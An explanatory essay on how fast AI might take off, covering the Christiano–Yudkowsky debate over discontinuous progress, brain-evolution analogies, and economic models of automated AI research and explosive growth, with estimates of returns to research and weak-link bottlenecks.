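Two of the AI Impacts trends concern AI. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump. AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. But a ten-year threshold is less suitable for software than for pyramids. The study did not count a 2008 chess result that was about four years ahead of the trend, though Grace called it eye-catching. A four-year lead could matter enormously when AI is close to human level.

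In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the win as something of a shock to the world, even though researchers can draw a gradual curve of progress afterwards. Shulman had bet on AlphaGo before the match, in large part because of the earlier trend in Go programs and DeepMind's enormous increase in spending on them. He agreed with Christiano's account of both.

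Shulman placed his bet in advance, which makes it much better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. But he also extrapolated from the version of AlphaGo that had already beaten a weaker professional, Fan Hui, and made assumptions about how DeepMind decided when to attempt a match. His success therefore shows that the last step was predictable, but not that the whole advance was. He also gave no figure for the spending, so his account can't separate the effect of money from that of better methods. At most, it supports Christiano's explanation that a large budget can produce a leap in a small field.

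Yudkowsky thought he had found a clearer counterexample in November 2021. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play old Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and its scores were nearly three times the previous best for so little practice. Yudkowsky told Christiano that the result, if true, looked like a straight refutation of Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same line of research. He thought scores were the wrong measure, and wanted to know how much more practice the older system would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern guessed that an efficient version of MuZero, DeepMind's program, would have needed about four times as much.

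Christiano was willing to believe the estimate, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that MuZero had doubled the efficiency of the best method from a year earlier, which had perhaps quadrupled that of the method before it. Successive gains of four, two and four times are hardly a break in the trend. SPR, not MuZero, had held the record on this test. It came from a much smaller academic group, and anyone who combined its way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching for moves could expect a better result. If DeepMind had tried seriously to improve on this test and failed, Christiano would have given a similar project only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a big advance.

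Christiano's main point was that few people cared about learning Atari games in two hours. He thought the problem was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He would have been very surprised if the method had turned out to be crucial to robotics, where large, well-funded teams were at work. Yudkowsky asked whether this view depended on AGI coming from the profitable mainstream of research and not from an obscure area, and Christiano agreed that something like that was essential to it. He expected the research leading to transformative AI to be more crowded than language modelling was in 2021.

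EfficientZero does not refute this, but it shows how much Christiano's forecast depends on the amount of competition. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher in the conversation, was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried the main technique, which seemed obvious to her and had been under discussion since about 2018. Christiano replied that DeepMind probably didn't care much about the problem. That is plausible, but it is also the kind of neglect that Yudkowsky expects near the end. Yudkowsky also pointed out that if one jump on a minor test is weak evidence, then smooth progress on minor tests should be weak evidence too.

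### Apes, elephants and neurons

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but ours are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually and gained no extra organ for engineering, yet only humans have been to the Moon. The web page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats this as evidence of at least one threshold in intelligence, where a little more of the same material has a vastly greater effect. If Anyone Builds It adds that nobody knows what threshold humans crossed, so nobody can tell how near AI is to it.

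AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* develops Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Natural selection rewards short-term physical and social success, and on that measure it is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids. A designer who wanted scientific ability could probably have obtained a poorer version of it from a chimpanzee-sized brain. Language let people pool what they learned, which may also explain much of the difference without a leap in individual intelligence.

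Christiano's response explains why chimpanzees are a bad model of a slightly worse AGI, but whether it implies smooth progress in AI depends on how well human researchers choose their targets. In the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of that response, one participant argues that people may be as short-sighted as evolution was and take a long time to notice big breakthroughs. The critique is tentative, and writing it moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

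By September 2021 the argument was about a much earlier period of evolution. Cotra understood Yudkowsky to mean that the important innovation came somewhere between the dinosaurs and some later primate or bird, and allowed those lineages to benefit more from larger brains. She asked why the equivalent innovation in AI should still be in the future, since it could be the neural network itself or backpropagation, the usual method of training one, and both were decades old.

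Shulman had once shared Yudkowsky's concern about evolution and looked for explanations. He thought the innovation in primates might have been in hardware. In rodents, brain mass rises roughly with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, while in primates the power is about 1.1. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would therefore weigh about 40 times as much, and a primate brain only about 13 times as much. Tightly packed neurons also shorten the time signals take to cross the brain.

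The distribution of neurons in the brain helps to explain why humans, rather than elephants, dominate the world. An elephant's brain weighs about two and a half times as much as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which seems to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's, at half the mass.

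Intelligence may also have been less useful to other animals. Shulman cited claims that the correlation between IQ and job performance is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but closer to 0.2 for simple manual work. If the equivalent figure for an elephant or an orca were 0.05 or 0.1, he estimated, extra intelligence would bring four to ten times less benefit. These are guesses, and he recognized that they don't settle the matter. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. If energy use rises with body mass to the power of two-thirds or three-quarters, an elephant uses about 12 to 16 times as much energy, so it could still have supported a much better brain.

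Among people, the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability is only about 0.3 to 0.4, so volume accounts for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in ability. Shulman suggested that curiosity, motivation and a long childhood account for some of the rest. He compared this to machine learning, where a model's performance depends on its size, its experience and the rewards used in training. He leaned towards this explanation but said it had not been conclusively shown.

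If Shulman is right, humans needed no secret algorithm, and AI may not need one either. But that doesn't rule out a threshold, since the version of the argument on the book's web page already assumes that humans run a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. Researchers still disagree about whether smooth growth in a mind's size produces a sudden change in what it can do. Language models offer a rough test. By the page's own figures, they grew from 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in about four years. That is like repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans five or six times. The models became far more useful, but no single increase opened a gap like the one between apes and humans. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because parameters are a crude counterpart to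 neurons and the threshold may lie at a larger size.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further and rejects the analogy altogether. He argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. He is opposing the view that AI training will produce a break like the one that occurred when evolution built brains that learn far faster than evolution does, and civilisation then advanced very quickly. The book's web page concedes part of this: AI systems have had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so acquiring these may not be a threshold for them as it was for our ancestors. It suggests that the missing capability could instead be long-term memory or continuous learning. That may be true, but the argument then depends much less on the comparison with chimpanzees.

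### Choosing a base rate

Before completing its study, AI Impacts described the base rate of large jumps as extremely low and found none of the arguments for expecting one near AGI convincing. Grace later wrote that the finished study made jumps seem more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Her data can make jumps look common or rare, depending on the measure. About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress on average. But they occurred at a rate of only about 0.001 per trend per year, which implies about a 1 per cent chance of one in a given trend in any decade. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, these figures are probably too high for technology in general.

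None of them can be taken directly as the probability of a jump in AI, which depends on what one measures, as the bomb shows, and on which past cases AI resembles. The smoother trends are the right comparison if AGI will come from a large industry that pushes steadily on measures its customers care about. Nuclear weapons or the ceramic superconductors, which conducted without resistance at temperatures that physicists had thought their theory ruled out, are a better comparison if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had. Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about which comparison is right.

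AI Impacts also left out cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, since every new invention produces one. Yudkowsky's core of general ability might be such a case. The group answers that a new ability important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in something older and broader, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is reasonable, but it depends on the new ability reaching the economy before it becomes dangerous, which Yudkowsky denies would happen.

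The historical record is most useful as evidence against the idea that large jumps are normal. It modestly favors Christiano over Yudkowsky on that point, but has almost no bearing on Shulman's forecast, which does not require a jump.

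## Theory: does automated AI research feed on itself

Shulman's forecast depends on a feedback loop from AI to AI research, which could die out if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show why machines that can design machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Like most people who model the loop, they start from an economic theory of research.

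### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, *A*, which is the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can produce. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. The equation is:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × (research effort)^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled. A team of constant size therefore slows down. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep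 growing steadily.

Now suppose that AI can do all of this research as well as people can, while the amount of compute stays the same. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^λ × *A*^(−β), or *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates without any new chips or people. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is known as the returns to research.

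One can estimate *r* from the period when people did the research. Progress stays steady only if growth in effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. *r* is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, *r* is one if both doubled every year, and two if efficiency doubled twice for every doubling of effort.

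The number of AI researchers in this model grows, but their intelligence stays the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research time to make itself more intelligent.

### Why an explosion can be slow

An *r* above one doesn't by itself mean fast progress. In the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases, each starting with a doubling that takes one year:

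| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer | 20 years | Never finish |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. When *r* is 1.2, the curve reaches infinity after about 15 years, but the fourth doubling still takes nearly ten months, so the first few years would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. When *r* is 0.75, progress never stops, but the eleventh doubling takes four years.

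The speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, *r* would still be 1.2, but the doublings would take 29 years in total. The speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. For all the doublings to fit into a single year, the first would have to take about 24 days in the middle row and about three months in the bottom row.

Shulman's forecast of less than a year from broadly human-level AI therefore requires more than an *r* above one. Research must already be very fast at that point, or *r* must be well above one, preferably both. Automation might provide the fast start. If it suddenly multiplied research effort by thirty, with λ at 0.6, progress would be nearly eight times as fast, and the 15 years would shrink to about two.

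Christiano's illustrative doubling times of twelve, six and three months shrink faster than the model allows. For each doubling to take half as long as the last, λ would have to be one and β zero, meaning no duplicated work and no increase in difficulty. Christiano was describing AI's impact in a world where spending and compute were also growing, so the model doesn't contradict him, but better software alone would probably not produce his series.

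### How long each cycle takes

In the equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, developers have to test a new method, train a model with it and deploy that model before the method can speed up research. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, and he argues that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected it.

Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time can depend on whether improvement is continuous or arrives in steps. If *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per unit of time, it reaches infinity after one unit. If the improvement instead arrives in steps, one per unit of time, and each step adds *A*², then *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite after any number of steps. Ord proves that with discrete cycles, however much each one improves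 *A*, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a new way to manufacture chips may take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably run out. He thinks it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI shortens the cycle, settle into much faster exponential growth once the cycle can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

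An explosion could still be fast despite these limits. If the shortest possible cycle were three months and each one doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow sixteenfold a year for as long as there were improvements to find. But the time each cycle takes is evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that AI would take a month, or possibly an hour, to go from mediocre to great at improving itself. A takeoff that fast would have to rely mainly on changes that AI can make without training a new model, or on training runs far shorter than today's.

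Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder further progress has become. The effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if the number is above one and fades if it is below one. The length of the cycle limits how fast the effect can grow. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows by at most a fifth every six months and takes nearly two years to double, no matter how much the developer spends.

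Rapid progress is therefore not good evidence that AI research has crossed the threshold. A developer with a huge budget can progress quickly without crossing it, and one that has just crossed it may look no different from before. Burtsev adds that the number can fall back below one as a line of research runs out of easy gains, which would end the explosion.

His model also bears on the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether a single system would improve itself or many would improve together. Companies learn from one another's papers, tools and former staff. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements at the other company add 0.4. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they reach 1.1. Whether growth passes the threshold could therefore depend on the industry as a whole, as Hanson's picture would suggest, and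 a company that cut itself off from the rest might fall below it.

Yudkowsky asked in 2021 what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Ord accepts that this is a problem. Chess programs, for instance, have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He shows that many measures would still give the same result on whether growth reaches infinity, but some would not. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake could go to infinity when its success rate merely reaches 100 per cent.

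### Compute as a second input

The standard model has only one input, labour, but AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. How much a huge supply of AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is below one, whichever input is scarce becomes a bottleneck.

Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, and that there is one unit of each. If the elasticity is one half, research output is 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute), which equals 1 at the start. As labour grows without limit, 1/labour goes to zero and output approaches 2. The table shows what happens to output when labour increases and compute doesn't:

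| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of one half and λ at 0.6, even infinitely many AI researchers would speed up progress by only about 50 per cent. The elasticity is hard to determine because doubling the workforce gives almost the same result in every column of the table. Experience with modest changes therefore reveals little about what a hundredfold increase would do.

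Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case. If the elasticity is above one, λ must exceed β, as usual. If the elasticity is exactly one, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights and λ at 0.6, β would have to be below 0.3, so the middle case in the earlier table would no longer lead to an explosion. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

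They tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between people and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff during those years. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to full size. Because the largest models kept growing, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute was getting cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers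 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages are rough estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate uses better data, but if its model were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer. Controlled experiments that vary labour and compute would be more informative than more years of this data.

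Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that past improvements in algorithms had mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, better algorithms raise a model's ability only up to a limit set by the amount of compute used to train it. A large improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until developers got more chips, and an explosion that relied on software alone would soon stall.

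### When AI can do only part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than with others. Suppose a system has two necessary steps, each using half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls by only about half. The result would be what they call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI is improving that step and slows down again once the other step accounts for nearly all of the compute.

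Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest where this might happen. AI agents can cheaply try thousands of prompts, or changes to the software around a model, and keep whatever works. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is harder for them to improve because testing a change at full scale is expensive.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds partial automation into the feedback model. He objects that in the standard model, enough first-year students could replace one brilliant researcher. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still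 need people, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks.

The share of tasks that still need people limits research output, but the limit rises steeply as that share shrinks. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, if AI could do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise output at most about sixfold compared with people working alone. If it could do 90 per cent, the limit would be about 370-fold. Bottlenecks therefore delay a takeoff but do not necessarily make it gradual, because they can hold back progress for a long time and then disappear within a few years.

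Davidson's 2023 takeoff report, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model, fits this pattern. According to Tadepalli, it is one of several models that use task elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67, so unautomated tasks are serious bottlenecks in it. Davidson still expected AI to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

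### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two sets of estimates in 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues had estimated *r* for chess programs the year before, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did so for two kinds of AI in an article for the research group Epoch AI. Tadepalli compares these results with his own:

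| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1–4 |

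Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above one. The ranges are wide enough to include very different outcomes. With λ at 0.6, a process that began with a one-year doubling would finish in under four years if *r* were 3.6, while each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last if *r* were 0.4.

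These figures apply to a world in which AI does all the research, which both Forethought papers assume. They don't show whether or when AI will reach that point, or how strong the loop is before then.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain itself today, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

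*r* × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in efficiency)

They set *r* to one, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled every year. They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. For the product to exceed one, each index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

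Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that scored about 16 points higher than those of early 2025, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating, though the effect per point seems to be increasing.

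On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs, while Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed pace of software progress, for which Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while inputs tripled, *r* would be about two and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the threshold would be 18 per cent. The measured shortfall is therefore smaller than the uncertainty about the threshold.

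A loop that is too weak today could also become strong enough just because AI takes over more of the work. In the standard model, when research is fully automated, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. The second and third quantities then multiply to one, and the condition is again that *r* exceeds one. The 2026 calibration is therefore compatible with Shulman's view that the explosion starts only at broadly human-level AI.

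Tadepalli's model combines the two approaches by having the share of automated tasks keep rising without ever reaching 100 per cent. He estimates how fast it rises from the time horizons of AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The research organisation METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined that trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and calculated that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute.

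By this calculation, capability improves about 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, while efficiency improves only 1.07 times as fast. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

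The efficiency result is very sensitive to what counts as research effort. Tadepalli uses the growth of staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. With the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for both staff and experimental compute, his figure would have been 0.84 and the explosion would have died out. His model also leaves out experimental and training compute as possible bottlenecks, so it excludes much of what Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. The capability result looks more secure, but it relies on just 96 test tasks. Real AI research includes work that is hard for reasons other than its length, such as deciding which question to pursue.

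The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in a 2026 analysis. They found that each unit of AI progress had required more research spending than the last. They concluded from their own model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But the standard model already allows for this through β. Rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it is fast enough to outweigh the extra researchers, and estimates of *r* differ on whether it is.

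### When compute and the economy grow too

Most of these models keep compute fixed because they assume a software explosion would be over before many new chips arrived. That assumption would fail if the explosion took several years. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a loop in which advances in one field of research help others, and another in which higher output pays for more research. Either loop can compensate for diminishing returns within AI software.

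Cunningham and colleagues include a version of the economic loop in which the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6, the others would have to contribute only 0.4 for the total to reach one. A single company can drive this process by spending its revenue on chips, before world output visibly changes. An explosion could therefore begin even if *r* is somewhat below one, but it could go no faster than companies can build chip factories and data centres. This is closer to what Christiano expects than to what Shulman expects.

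The software loop might also run without affecting most of the economy, because it needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this acceleration is most likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could improve quickly there while remaining mediocre at jobs where success is hard to define or good data are scarce. World output might then barely change early in an explosion. Yudkowsky also expects output to barely change, but because of regulation. Here the cause would be uneven ability, and nobody would need to discover a hidden core of general intelligence.

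## Theory: could AI multiply economic growth

Faster AI research would transform the world economy only if AI could also do a large share of the work outside AI research. Most standard growth models predict that if it could, growth would be explosive, meaning that gross world product would rise by about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the present rate.

### When output can buy workers

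Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that labour is unusual because it is a main source of growth, yet investment can't increase it the way it can add machines. AI that could replace workers would remove this restriction. Output could be invested in more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas, and the ideas would make every worker more productive.

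The strength of this loop depends on how much output rises when an economy doubles everything it can invest in. With twice the machines and workers, it can produce twice as much using existing technology and do twice as much research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort in the US economy eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2^(1 + 0.32), or about 2.5. Because the exponent is above one, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, so the next doubling comes sooner and growth accelerates.

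Without AI workers, the economy can double only its machines and its research. If machines account for 30 per cent of production, output rises by a factor of 2^(0.3 + 0.32), or about 1.5, which is less than double, so the loop dies out. The return of 0.32 is far below the estimates of *r* for AI software, most of which are around one. It is still enough for an explosion when AI adds workers, because they produce goods as well as ideas. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

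Erdil and Besiroglu also give a cruder argument that needs no new ideas at all. Suppose that technology stands still and society invests a share *s* of its output in AI workers and machines. By their calculation, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

They estimated that enough hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, in which case an economy would have to save only 20 per cent of its output, a normal rate for Western countries. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If it is ten times greater than they assumed, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Cheaper chips would reduce the saving required. The price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would make it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

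The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would require saving about 83 per cent of output. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for physical work, at least until robots become cheap.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

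Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has accelerated significantly over the last 10,000 years. In 2020, David Roodman had fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of that output. Over the last 150 years, however, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate. Someone who extends the longer trend might expect growth to accelerate again, while someone who extends the recent one would expect it to continue at the same rate.

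Davidson thought one theory could explain both trends. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1900, families in richer countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore this feedback loop, because more output could be used to create more of them.

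One objection is that electricity, cars and computers changed everyday life without raising US growth per person above its usual rate of about 2 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these technologies could replace labour in general. That is a good reason to treat AI differently from earlier inventions, but it doesn't show that the theory is right. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how reliable the early data are and how well models of accelerating growth fit them. Some economists think that institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas, in which case a huge supply of AI workers might not be enough to multiply growth.

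The historical record also gives a reason to expect new obstacles. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after the beginning of agriculture before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if one such bottleneck appears per thirtyfold acceleration, there is about a 40 per cent chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They thought the true chance was substantially lower, but a single past bottleneck is too little evidence for much confidence either way.

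### Weak links and cost disease

Suppose that every product takes ten hours of work, and AI learns to do eight of them for free. The other two hours still need a person. Someone who used to make one product in ten hours can now make five, and further improvement in the AI's part of the work will not raise that number. Economists call the remaining human tasks weak links. They account for nearly all of the product's cost, because everything else is free. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease, in which the work that is hardest to improve absorbs a growing share of spending and holds back overall growth.

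When AI does four-fifths of the work for free, output rises exactly fivefold only if every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the displaced people move to the remaining work. Output rises more if plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, and less if the displaced people stay idle. The table shows how much output grows at three elasticities of substitution between tasks, where zero means fixed proportions.

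| Elasticity between tasks | People and equipment move to the remaining work | They stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | No gain |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 5 times |

Even if the total gain in output is limited, it can still come quickly. If output rises fivefold in six years, it grows by about 30 per cent a year, which is explosive while it lasts. If the same increase takes thirty years, growth is only about 5.5 per cent a year.

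In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3 and hold the amount of non-automated work constant, as in the right-hand column. They calculate that if AI were infinitely productive in all the tasks software now does, which make up about 2 per cent of the US economy, output would rise by less than 2 per cent. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

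These results are surprisingly small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everything now spent on cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, the same elasticity would give a gain of nearly 80 per cent. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, because redundant accountants can learn other work but can't substitute for factories or land.

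### How quickly the weak links could disappear

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If machines had stopped taking over tasks from people in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. But they measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

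They then simulated the future, allowing automation to speed up research and research to speed up automation. In the March 2026 draft, they ran one simulation with machines improving at the historical pace of private business and another with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
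| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | Approaches 19% a year, extremely slowly | Infinite output before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The simulations start in 2020, so the computer-industry case begins with growth at about twice its actual rate. Its dates are not forecasts, but the shape of its growth path is more informative. Jones and Tonetti give a simplified version in which output follows almost the same kind of hyperbola as the one that passed Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, and reaches infinity after about 23 years. Weak links delay the explosion, but growth still rises for many years before it.

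*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to weak links, but the speed of automation matters at least as much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies to a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Jones and Tonetti based both simulations on how fast machines improved in the past. A reader who expects human-level AGI within a few years could accept their reasoning about weak links and still reject their dates.

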